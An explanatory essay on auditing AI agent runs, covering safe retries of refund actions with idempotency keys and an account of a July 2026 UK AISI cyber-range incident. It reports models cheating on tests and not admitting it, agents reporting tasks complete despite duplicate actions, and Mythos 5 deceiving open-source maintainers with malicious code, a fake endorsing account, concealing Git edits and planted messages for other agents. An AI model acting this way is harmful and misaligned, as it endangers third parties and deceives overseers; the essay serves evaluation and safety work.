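Asking the model would have been a poor substitute for checking what it did. Every model that AISI examined for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI's researchers asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and called them wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that models wrote while working was also unreliable. It often omitted the prohibited action, and in some cases a model considered whether the action would be cheating and then went ahead.

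Kirgis and colleagues argue from many such cases that evaluators have to read the logs of a run, meaning its inputs, every step of execution, its outputs and the grading. Their examples include agents that fixed a software bug by finding the later repair in the project's history, and agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the right amount. A list of changes would show the size of a wrong refund, which a bare "fail" would not, but it wouldn't show where a correct repair came from.

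On 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were about equal. The database can show an improper refund, but only the conversation shows that the customer talked the agent into it. A company would want to know that before letting the agent serve real customers.

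Evaluators can prevent shortcuts by building better tests. For example, Kimi K3 could not have used GitHub if Frontier had blocked it. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory, but argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut, particularly in long tasks. The Kimi case supports both points, since the fix was simple and the record of the run showed what to fix.

How an agent gets a result matters as well as the result itself, especially in a test, which is meant to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. An agent that found the test's answers online has given little evidence that it can break into another system with no published answers. The method matters less in a real run, because a customer mostly cares whether her address is right. But even the shop would care about the method if its agent had searched a hundred other customers' records to confirm one address.

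A stronger, practical objection is that logs can run to millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), so evaluators use other language models to read them, and those models make mistakes too. The reply is that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that a few readings cost less than many new runs. AISI's experience only partly supports this reply. Its researchers revised their automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms, still treat its counts as lower bounds, and read transcripts by hand before they publish capability results.

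How thorough the reading has to be depends on its purpose, which Kirgis and colleagues advise choosing first. A search for deleted databases should above all avoid missing one, since there will be few candidates and a person can quickly dismiss false alarms. Measuring how common a behaviour is requires more care with both missed cases and false alarms. Whoever writes the criteria should compare the automated labels with human judgements on logs that weren't used to write the criteria. This comparison matters even more when a developer searches very large numbers of stored transcripts.

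The log must also include enough context to interpret it. Without the agent's instructions, a reader can't tell whether a shortcut was allowed. The practical guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes the task, the environment, the tools and what the agents knew in its worked example. Developers had told those agents that they were solving cybersecurity problems, but not explicitly that they were being evaluated.

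After labelling the runs, the analyst should count how often the behaviour appears in successful runs and in failed ones. If agents looked for an answer key mostly in failed runs, the searches probably did not inflate their scores much. An organisation about to give those agents access to its files would still want to know about the searches.

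## Which actions can be repeated after a lost response

An evaluator can compare snapshots after a run ends, but an agent whose request times out has to decide during the run whether to send it again. Suppose a customer returns a lamp from a 120-euro order, and the shop's support agent asks the payment provider to refund 40 euros, but the call times out. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the request never arrived, the provider is still working on it, or the refund is complete and only the response was lost.

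Whether a refund can safely be repeated after a lost response can depend on whether it covers the whole payment. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies such failures in a simulated payment service where refunds are naturally idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. This makes sense for a full refund, since nobody can return the whole payment twice. But a provider could refund 40 euros from a 120-euro payment three times.

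The customer ends up with the following amounts:

| What the agent does after the timeout | Request never arrived | Request still in progress | Refund complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing more | 0 euros | 40 euros | 40 euros |
| Retries blindly | 40 euros | 80 euros | 80 euros |
| Checks the status and retries if it finds no refund | 40 euros | 80 euros | 40 euros, or 80 if the status is out of date |
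| Retries with the original idempotency key | 40 euros | 40 euros | 40 euros |

The bottom row assumes that the first request carried the key and that the provider still remembers and enforces it.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a rule for when a retry is justified. Let *W* be the set of situations consistent with everything the agent knows. A retry *a* is justified if

Protected(*a*) or, for every *w* in *W*, Ended(*w*) and NoEffect(*w*).

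A retry is protected if a valid key guarantees that the action will not take effect twice. An unprotected retry is justified only if the evidence establishes that the first attempt has ended, had no effect, and cannot take effect later. After the timeout, *W* contains all three situations in the table, so a blind retry is unjustified even if the customer receives the right amount. An auditor should record what evidence the agent had when it retried, as well as the outcome.

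### An experiment with checked retries

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools. They designed it for four types of failure, which for a refund might look like this:

- Timeout after dispatch: the provider received the request, but its answer never reached the agent.
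- Delayed visibility: the refund is complete, but the provider's list of refunds doesn't show it yet.
- Partial success: the provider recorded the refund but did not credit the customer's card.
- Stale conflict: the refund fails because a colleague changed the order after the agent read it.

The wrapper sends every request with an idempotency key. If the response is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and then checks whether the postcondition is true, false or unknown. It retries only if the postcondition is false, and it uses the same key. Someone has to write a specific check for each action. For example, a check that only looks for a refund on the order would accept a refund of 4 euros even if that was the wrong amount.

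As written, the published procedure returns "failure" after the last permitted retry without checking that retry's response. A refund that succeeded on the last retry would therefore appear in the log as failed. Anyone who copies the procedure should add a final check and record the outcome as unknown if that check is inconclusive.

The experiment used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, with simulated tools and two tasks. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The probability of a timeout was 5%, 20% or 35%, and the other faults became more common as it increased. The comparison agent had instructions to retry failed calls without checking anything and to leave out keys. Both agents faced the same sequence of faults and could retry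 each operation once. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, for a total of 300.

| Task | Faults | Runs with duplicates: blind retry | Runs with duplicates: wrapper | Task success: blind retry | Task success: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
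| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Duplicates fell in all six settings. Mansoor and colleagues call every reduction significant, but only four have *p*-values below 0.05. The other two *p*-values, for customer activation at low and medium faults, are 0.0502 and 0.0622. With 25 runs per cell, that difference in *p*-values doesn't mean much.

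At the high fault level, the wrapped agent succeeded in every activation run but repeated some action in a fifth of them. The success score measured only the end state, so it must have missed those repeats. Mansoor and colleagues point out that the check can read outdated data, which can lead to a mistaken retry. The remaining duplicates are still a little puzzling, because a key enforced by the receiver should have made even a mistaken retry harmless. Some repeats were probably sent with a different key or to a simulated tool that did not enforce keys.

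A separate test on the activation task compared blind retries with two versions of the wrapper. Blind retries succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. The version that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% and produced duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking, and allowing retries may have done some harm.

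The comparison agent followed nearly the worst policy available, and newer models often check without a wrapper. Li tested the checking part of the wrapper with four newer models. Checking lowered the share of runs with duplicates from 40% to 35% for the weakest model, mai-code-1.1-flash. The share stayed at 23% for Claude Opus 5.5 and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

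Mansoor and colleagues don't report how much overhead the wrapper adds. In Li's test, the average run made 8.7 tool calls with or without the wrapper. With it, the average run used 15,700 tokens instead of 15,500 and took 1.6 simulated minutes instead of 1.7. If those figures hold for real services, overhead is not a good reason to skip the check.

### Refunds that are still in progress

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Suppose an agent always gets the refund paid within time *T* of the timeout when the first request never arrived. Only a second request can pay it, so the agent must send one by then. Now suppose the first request is still in progress and takes effect after a delay *δ*, and a refund takes time *λ* to appear in the provider's list. If *δ* > *T* + *λ*, every check the agent makes before its second request finds no refund, just as if the first request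 had been lost. The agent therefore sends the second request here too, and the customer receives 80 euros. If *T* is ten minutes and *λ* is two, any first refund that takes longer than twelve minutes is duplicated.

If the provider publishes a guarantee that no request takes effect more than *Δ* after it was sent, the agent can wait for *Δ* + *λ* and then trust the check. Li tried this with requests that always took effect after 90 seconds, and waiting two minutes got each action done exactly once in 99% of runs. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved only 84%, and the average run lasted almost 50 simulated minutes. With keys available everywhere and software that attached them automatically, the figure was 94%, and the average run lasted a minute and a half.

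Li's full study has 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. When only the response was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the request was still in progress, and in 74% when the network delivered a single request twice. In those double-delivery runs, the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check, so only an idempotency key on the first request could have prevented the duplicate. Most of the simulated services did not accept keys. When Li made all six accept them, agents attached a key in 98% of runs with faults, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

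Being able to check an action's status can lead to more duplicates. The strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of actions that they could check but not protect with a key, compared with 13% of actions on services with no status check. Without a check, the models usually asked a person, who could find out what had happened, but when they could check, they relied on a list that could not yet contain the refund.

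An auditor will rarely learn about duplicate actions from the agent, which reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained one. Duplicates can also be missing from the transcript, because many client libraries (the ready-made code that sends requests) retry automatically after a timeout. When Li simulated a library that retried up to three times without the model seeing it, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A transcript could then contain one refund call although the provider received four, so the auditor needs the provider's log or a record of the network traffic.

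### Recording the intent before sending

An idempotency key works only if the sender still has it when the request times out. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* advises developers to calculate the key from the operation's inputs and look it up in a store before acting. If the store holds a successful result, the software returns that result. Otherwise, the software carries out the operation and saves the result.

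This leaves a gap if the shop's server crashes after the provider has paid but before the server saves the result. The store would be empty, just as if nobody had sent the request. A provider that enforces keys would still prevent a second payment, but the shop's own records would not show that the outcome was unknown. Writing down the intent first closes the gap. For the refund, the steps are:

1. Record the intent before doing anything else: refund 40 euros on order 731 for return case R-58, with the exact arguments and the time.
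2. Derive a key from whatever identifies this operation, here the shop's account, the word "refund" and the case number, and save it with the intent.
3. Set the status to "sent, outcome unknown", then send the request with the key. If the server crashes at any point after this, the record will still be accurate.
4. When the response arrives, save it together with the provider's own refund number, and update the status.
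5. On a timeout, look up the key before acting, first in the shop's record and then with the provider if it offers such a search. If the refund is complete, record that and stop. If it is in progress, wait.
6. If the lookup settles nothing and the key is still valid, send the saved request again with the same key. If the key has expired, or the provider never accepted keys, leave the outcome as unknown and ask a person to get the provider's log.

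A random or derived idempotency key works if the shop creates it once per refund and saves it before the first attempt. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), an internet draft that expired in April 2026, recommends a random identifier, while AWS warns against generating a random identifier at the time of a retry. A derived key has the advantage that a restarted agent can recalculate it.

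The case number belongs in the key because the customer's name and the amount don't identify a refund. If a customer returns two lamps at 40 euros each, the shop owes her two refunds, and a key made from only her name and the amount would block one. Mansoor and colleagues instead calculate the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a "timestamp bucket", a block of time such as an hour. This allows an identical refund later, but software that recalculates the key for a retry at 15:01 will get a different key from the one it used at 14:59.

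### How keys fail

The simplest failure is retrying with a new key. When Li made keys available everywhere, agents re-sent 432 requests with the original key while the first was still in progress, and none produced a duplicate. In two other cases the agent made a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. In 56 more the first attempt had no key, and 68% produced duplicates, because a key added later can't protect a request that has already been sent. Li therefore suggests that the harness assign one fixed key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

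Models can also pick up the wrong key from their context. Liu and colleagues gave models the valid key and a clear explanation of how it worked, then added a line containing an invalid key. When they labeled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 trials, used the invalid one in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. When they labeled it "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models made no errors under any wording. The test covered only four software tasks and a few phrasings chosen by the researchers, so it doesn't give a general error rate. Luna's errors are still a good reason to let ordinary code handle the keys.

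If the agent keeps the key but changes the amount to 45 euros, a well-built provider refuses the request. Jena and Dalal propose error code 422 for this, and code 409 for a retry that arrives while the first request is still being processed. *Idempotent requests*, from the documentation of the payment company Stripe, also describes comparing the new parameters with the original ones and returning an error if they differ. Neither error is evidence that the refund failed. A 422 means only that the provider has already received this key with other arguments, and a 409 means that the first refund may still go through.

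A language model may reword a request when it retries. It might give the reason for a refund as "lamp arrived damaged" in the first request and "damaged lamp" in the second. If the software calculates the key from the whole request, the new wording produces a new key and the customer may be refunded twice. If the key stays the same but the provider compares every field, the retry fails with an error. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) calculates the key from selected fields, so a reworded reason need not change the key. Those fields must include everything that distinguishes one refund from another. Re-sending the saved request, instead of asking the model to write it again, avoids the problem.

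Keys also expire. Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, after which it treats a request with that key as new. According to Chargebee's *Idempotent requests*, the billing service recognises repeats for only 30 minutes. Suppose an auditor finds the unresolved refund two days later and sends the saved request with the saved key. If the provider has deleted the key, it may pay the refund again. The record of the intent should therefore include the time of the first attempt and the provider's retention period for keys.

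A request ID can be mistaken for an idempotency key. Under the current version of the Model Context Protocol, a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to send it again with a new request ID. The provider therefore can't use that ID to recognise a repeated refund, so the key has to be sent separately, for instance as one of the tool's arguments. An optional extension gives long operations a handle that the client can use to check their status, but this helps only if the handle arrived before the connection broke. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it.

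### Taking back a second refund

If the shop has refunded the customer 40 euros twice, it can charge her 40 to correct the total. This is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one. It does not restore the original state. Her bank statement now has three entries instead of one, and she may have received two refund notices and spent the money. The charge may also need her consent, incur a fee or fail because her card has expired.

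Li's scoring separately counts how many times an action took effect during the run and how many of those effects remain at the end. For the refund, the counts would be two and one. Li still treats this as a duplicate because the customer had the extra money for a while.

Compensation restores the balance only if it offsets an effect that someone has observed. Suppose the first refund never arrived and the retry paid 40 euros. If the shop assumes that both went through and charges the customer 40, she ends up with no refund. The shop should confirm in the provider's records that both refunds went through before it charges her. The charge can also time out, so it needs its own recorded intent and its own key.

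If the provider lets the shop cancel the second refund before the money leaves, that is better than charging the customer to recover it. The refund may then never reach the customer's bank. The auditor should still record the duplicate and its cancellation, because the same fault could affect the next customer.

### Classes to write in the log

A log needs a short way to record which actions can be repeated. *ADR-111* (2026), from Netresearch, which develops an AI extension for the website system TYPO3, defines three classes of action: read-only, idempotent write and non-idempotent write. The classes address a problem in the extension's queue. A worker process claims a run for a limited time and renews the claim only between steps. If a tool call takes longer than the claim lasts, the queue treats the worker as dead and carries out the run again, which could repeat a write.

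All of the extension's own tools were read-only when Netresearch wrote the document, so the design was preparation for later tools that could make changes. The design also requires a run to fail if a tool has made a change but the software could not store the audit record. The queue does not retry such a run, because the change has already happened. This rule is sensible for a refund, although it can't restore the missing record.

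An unknown outcome isn't a fourth class of tool. The class describes the action in general, while the outcome describes one attempt, so an evaluator should log them in separate columns. Combining them gives a usable guide:

| Class of action | First attempt had no effect, and has ended | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Repeat if the agent still has permission to read | Repeat under the same condition |
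| Idempotent write | Repeat if the change is still wanted | Repeat only if nobody has changed the same data since |
| Non-idempotent write with a valid key | Repeat; use a new key if the provider has saved a final error under the old one | Repeat with the original key and the original arguments |
| Non-idempotent write without a valid key | Repeat | Do not repeat; wait for a guaranteed limit to pass and check, or ask a person |

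The 40-euro refund moves down a row in the table when its key expires, so the log should record a time next to the class. It should also include the key's identifier, the number of attempts that reached the provider, any compensating action, and the source of the class. The table doesn't apply if an evaluator only resamples the model from a stored transcript without carrying out its tool calls, because nothing reaches the provider.

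### What HTTP methods and tool hints promise

The source of an action's class matters because most classes start as somebody's declaration. In HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most online services use, that declaration comes with the request's method. GET is safe, meaning read-only, while DELETE and PUT, which stores a given version of something, are idempotent. According to MDN, PATCH and POST, which a refund request would normally use, carry no such guarantee.

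The HTTP method is only a rough guide to whether a request can be repeated. Developers also use POST for long searches, which change nothing. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) proposes a separate method for these searches that is explicitly safe and idempotent, so that software can retry them automatically. A POST refund with an enforced idempotency key can be as repeatable as a PUT, but the method's name doesn't show this. The current HTTP standard allows for such cases. According to ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?*, a client following the standard should not automatically retry a non-idempotent request unless it knows that repeating it is safe or can detect that the original never took effect. Liu and colleagues apply a similar rule to agents.

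Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, each tool can carry four optional hints, which indicate whether it is read-only, destructive, idempotent, or open-world, meaning that it deals with outside entities. After a timeout, the idempotent hint matters most, because a client may take it to mean that calling the tool again with the same arguments is safe. The arguments must stay the same, because a refund tool that takes a key as an argument can correctly carry this hint and still pay twice if the model changes the key.

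| System | Term for an action that changes nothing | Term for a repeatable write | If the author declares nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | Safe | Idempotent | The method is always present; POST and PATCH guarantee nothing |
| Model Context Protocol | Read-only hint | Idempotent hint | The client should assume a destructive, non-idempotent write |
| Netresearch's extension | Read-only | Idempotent write | The software treats the tool as read-only |

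Netresearch's default is riskier because if a developer adds a refund tool and forgets to declare its class, the software treats it as a tool that changes nothing. The design is stricter with old records, where it treats unknown tool names as non-idempotent writes. The definitions of "read-only" also differ slightly. HTTP lets a safe request leave an entry in the server's log, while Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* describes read-only tools as having no side effects beyond using computing resources.

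These labels are only claims by the tool's author, who may have been careless or thinking only of the main database. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a server that marks a tool as read-only and deletes the user's files anyway.

### Testing a label on a copy

An evaluator can test such a claim without risking real money. The test needs a copy of the shop's system, a test account with the payment provider, and a mailbox that catches outgoing messages so that no customer receives them. It also needs a log of every effect, including any later reversed.

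1. Save the state, call the tool once, and save the state again. If the label is "read-only", any change other than ordinary logging contradicts it.
2. Call the tool again with the same arguments. Compare the states before and after this second call, and ignore whether the two responses match. An idempotent refund tool leaves one refund of 40 euros.
3. Look beyond the main database. Munjal, in slides for a 2026 developer conference, lists emails, automatic notifications to other systems, audit entries and usage meters among the effects to count. A tool that refunds once but emails twice is only partly idempotent.
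4. Reset the copy and send two identical calls at the same moment. Some tools check for an existing refund before creating one, and two simultaneous calls can both find none.
5. Reset it again, let the payment go through, and cut the connection before the response arrives. Then retry.
6. Hold the first request back until the retry has finished, then release it. A tool that relies on a status check will probably fail here.
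7. Try the ways in which keys fail: a new key, the old key with 45 euros, a reworded reason, and a key older than the provider's limit.

The reset between tests is essential because a refund left over from one test could make a call in the next test look idempotent. Scripted calls work better than a live agent for these tests, since a model might not retry, which would leave the tool untested. Li used 31 scripted tests to confirm that the simulated services behaved as intended before any model used them.

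If a test produces even one duplicate refund, the action is wrongly labelled as safe to repeat. A test with no duplicates is weaker evidence that the label is right, because it covers only the version, settings and timings tested, and the provider's test account may keep idempotency keys for longer than the real one. The evaluator should record the date and tool version with the result, and repeat the test when the tool or the provider's interface changes.

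## The UK AI Security Institute's test runs of July 2026

Testing an agent on a copy protects the real system only if the agent can't reach anything outside the copy. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set agents to attack simulated networks but left the agents connected to the internet, and some acted against real people. AISI published its public summary, *Incident Report*, alongside a longer technical report.

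The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network that imitates real systems, and the agent's task is typically to find a protected piece of data inside it. Seven models made 122 runs on the two ranges. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems. The institute had enabled internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous uses. Agents could reach the internet without breaking out of their virtual machines, and the institute reports that none tried to break out.

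AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The breakdown below also uses Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which gives the number of runs for the company's model, Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

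In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainers of a public open-source project into accepting malicious code. Other actions included planting instructions for other people's AI tools and leaving messages for other agents.

"Unsanctioned" here means outside the intended scope of the test. Nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they must not do on the internet, according to the technical report, as quoted by Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. An auditor checking whether the actions complied with policy would first have to note that the policy for internet use was unwritten.

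The number 19 refers to distinct actions. AISI says that these were not 19 separate incidents, and that most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The count depends on how the analyst divides a long effort. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, describes a figure from the technical report that includes emails to both maintainers and five file transfers, which could be counted as one action or seven. The number of affected runs is easier to reproduce because a run has a fixed start and end. A count of actions should also exclude plans, such as the new identity the agent considered adopting, because they change nothing outside the transcript.

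### From a network alert to 122 transcripts

The activity began on 25 July, according to AISI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* gives the date as 26 July, perhaps because its editors used another time zone or counted a different event as the start.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. This was the first alert, three days into the activity. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that the use of Tor looked odd because the agents already had legitimate internet access. Most of the activity took place on GitHub, and ordinary connections to it were permitted, so they didn't stand out. Network monitoring can show which machine sent data, when, and how much, but it normally can't show who received data sent through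 Tor.

The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had submitted on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. Over the following hours and days, staff searched all the runs with automated scans and expert reading.

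On GitHub, one account defended the code, and a second account, apparently belonging to someone else, said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. No outsider could have connected both accounts to one agent without the transcript. The figure Willison describes includes a summary of the model's reasoning, in which it plans to delay the second comment so that the two look independent. But the transcript couldn't show what the recipients of the agent's messages did with them.

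GitHub's records can show when each account was created, what it posted and which users it interacted with. They are the better source for what the public saw, but they don't identify the run behind an account. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service, and worked with AISI to notify the users the model had contacted.

Those users are the fourth source. They know what arrived, whether they opened it and what happened on their computers. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware. AISI's summary credits a human maintainer with catching the code. Both accounts can be right, since Demir's warning could have led the maintainer to reject the code.

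The sources are harder to reconcile on the order of events. SecurityBrief UK reports that the agent sent its emails after the project had rejected the code twice and the second account had endorsed it. In the figure Willison describes, the emails come before anyone had publicly identified the malware, and the endorsement comes afterwards. Timestamps from the mail service and GitHub could show which order is correct.

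### Effects without identified harm

AISI wrote in August that its investigation had "not identified any resulting real-world harm", but that some actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances. One of these effects was on the machine of a member of the public, who suspected the code was malicious and ran it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment. The person's caution kept the consequences small, but an auditor would still be wrong to record "no effect".

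The following table separates what the published accounts establish from the evidence that could reveal more:

| Action outside the test | Effect established | Where to look for further effects |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting malicious code to the project | The submission became public; the maintainer did not accept it | The project's full history, and any copies people downloaded |
| Getting another person to run the code | The agent briefly had access to that person's isolated environment | Logs of that environment and its outgoing connections |
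| Emailing the maintainers and sending them files | Messages and files left the test | Delivery and download logs, and the recipients' machines |
| Leaving accounts and instructions on GitHub | Agents in later runs found and used them | Transcripts of all later runs, and GitHub's login records |

AISI assessed each event for its potential to cause real-world harm, rather than for the harm it caused. The attempt on the open-source project had a high potential for harm, because a project's code reaches everyone who installs it, but it never changed the project. The access to one isolated environment did happen, but it was less dangerous. An evaluator needs to record potential harm and actual harm in separate columns, or a reader may assume that a serious attempt had a serious effect.

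The wording about harm became firmer between August and October. The technical report, as Willison quotes it, says that "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted". In a post from October, AISI (2026) says that "no real-world harm was caused". Supporting the October statement would take evidence from everyone who received a file, ran the code or dealt with the fake accounts. A search that finds no harm supports the earlier wording, and an auditor should keep that wording unless later checks covered all of these people.

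Others describe the same events more severely. Anthropic says the actions "impacted real people and organizations". The AI Incident Database lists developers, maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed, though its description repeats that AISI identified no resulting harm. Much of this difference is over what the word "harm" covers. Someone whom an agent deceived, or who spent an evening answering fake reviewers, has lost something even if their computer is undamaged. It is clearer to list the effects first and then say which count as harm.

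### A public page that the agent had edited

When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent rewrote the Git history. Git, the system GitHub is built on, stores code as a series of saved versions. An author can replace some of their own versions with cleaned-up ones, and anyone who later opens the page sees the replacements. According to SecurityBrief UK, the agent also called the malicious code an accident, made superficial changes and resubmitted it.

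An investigator who relied on the page alone could have concluded that a contributor had proposed harmless code, a second person had checked it, and a third had made a false accusation. This case is harder than one in which an agent deletes a file from its own test machine, because other people were also using the misleading page and had to decide whether to trust the code.

The earlier version may survive in several places. The transcript should contain the text and code that the agent sent. GitHub may hold the replaced versions and the times of the edits. Anyone who downloaded the code before the edit has a copy, and a maintainer may have notification emails containing the agent's original comments. These sources are worth comparing because each has gaps. For instance, GitHub could have rejected or shortened a post that appears in full in the transcript.

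Git gives each saved version an identifier calculated from its contents and history, so changed code gets a new identifier. If the person who raised the alarm wrote down the identifier, an auditor can later check that a recovered copy is the version that person saw, which a screenshot doesn't allow.

The edit needs its own row in the audit, with the old text, the new text and the time. The time matters because an edit made before any complaint might be an ordinary correction, but one made minutes after an accusation of malware is evidence of concealment. An evaluator can't make somebody else's website tamper-evident, but the harness can save a copy of a public page immediately after each time the agent writes to it and store that copy where the agent has no access.

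### Runs that affected later runs

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and artefacts it had left behind, and agents in later runs found and used them. Willison describes the figure as showing a fake automated message, addressed to the next AI agent, saying that the malicious submission had been approved.

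Evaluators commonly reset the test machine between runs, which deletes the files and settings the last agent left. Such a reset would not have removed an account on GitHub or a message on a public page. Even a fuller clean-up between runs might not have been enough, because AISI says it was assessing some of these agents simultaneously. Two agents running at once can exchange information through any website that both can write to.

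The leftovers also make the figures harder to interpret. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate would be roughly 11% to 35%. They weren't all independent, so the interval does not apply. Let *p* be the rate of such actions in a run that finds no leftovers, *q* the rate in a run that finds them, and *c* the share of runs that do. The evaluator then observes, on average,

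(1 − *c*)*p* + *cq*.

If, for example, *p* were 5%, *q* 40% and *c* one half, the observed rate would be 22.5%, although no individual run would have that rate. A company that wants to know how the model behaves on a clean network needs *p*, which an evaluator can estimate only by recording which runs came across the leftovers.

The same problem affects the comparison between developers. Risky Bulletin guesses that GPT-5.6 Sol "likely" discovered the instructions that Mythos 5 had left. If so, Sol's two actions are weak evidence of what it would have done on its own. An auditor could find out by checking Sol's transcript for a tool response that contained those instructions before the first unsanctioned action.

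That check should cover all 122 runs, including those that looked normal. An agent may have read the messages and ignored them, which would be useful to know. Another may have solved the challenge with information from an earlier run, in which case its score would overstate its ability.

The prompts also differed between runs. In some, AISI had misconfigured the task, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but adds that some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. Anyone analysing the runs therefore needs to know each run's exact prompt and which leftovers the agent was exposed to.

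### Copy first, then remove

Stopping the agents and isolating the institute's machines contained the incident within an hour, but did not recall the emails or remove anything from GitHub. AISI and GitHub removed the artefacts together at some point before the institute published its account on 4 August. Until they did, a new run could have found them.

Before repeating a run that reached the internet, an evaluator should have a record of:

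- Every account the agent created or used, with the service, the account name, the creation time and the run.
- Every public post and code submission, in each version, with the times of edits and the replies from other people.
- Every message and file sent, with the recipient, the time, the service's own identifier and the date on which any download link expires.
- Every outside machine on which the agent's code is known to have run, and what its owner found there.
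- Every item from an earlier run that the agent read or used.

The evaluator should copy this material before anyone removes it. A transcript contains other people's replies only if the agent read them, so deleting a public discussion can destroy the only record of what the maintainer wrote. Recipients may need the original file to check whether their computers are affected. Outside reviewers need the evidence too. AISI arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the incident.

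A malicious file that strangers can still download shouldn't stay online for the sake of an audit. The evaluator can ask the platform to hide it from the public immediately while keeping the file, its edit history and the account records. If the platform can only delete the file, and making a complete copy would take hours, deletion shouldn't wait for the copy, just as an urgent database repair shouldn't.

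Removal needs its own postcondition. A reasonable one is that nobody can log in to the agent's accounts and a search from an unrelated machine finds none of its posts. The search terms should come from the transcripts, because a later agent would probably try similar words. According to the figure in the technical report, Mythos 5 found the open-source project by searching GitHub for keywords related to the test's setting, and apparently mistook it for part of the task.

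Some copies will be out of reach, for example in somebody's inbox or a search engine's cache. An agent can also now read the published reports about the incident online. Changing the names and keywords in the challenge makes this material harder to find and less useful to an agent that does find it. Blocking the agent from writing to outside sites is safer, though the agent could still read what earlier agents had left.

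The saved copies create a privacy problem because they contain the names and messages of people who never agreed to take part in a test. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each could analyse unredacted transcripts, and that a larger group could see versions without the sensitive details.

### Repeating the run without the internet

AISI said in August that it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", which suggests it took them for part of the exercise. To investigate, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted the task from the stored transcript without letting the model reach anything real (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

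Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can work with, so the harness periodically replaces the earlier steps with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary for the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In one set of trials the model continued the task for up to 50 turns, and in another it answered direct questions about the maintainer and the scope. A separate program without internet access generated simulated tool responses, using details from the original transcripts. AISI could do this only because it had kept the tools' responses as well as the agent's requests.

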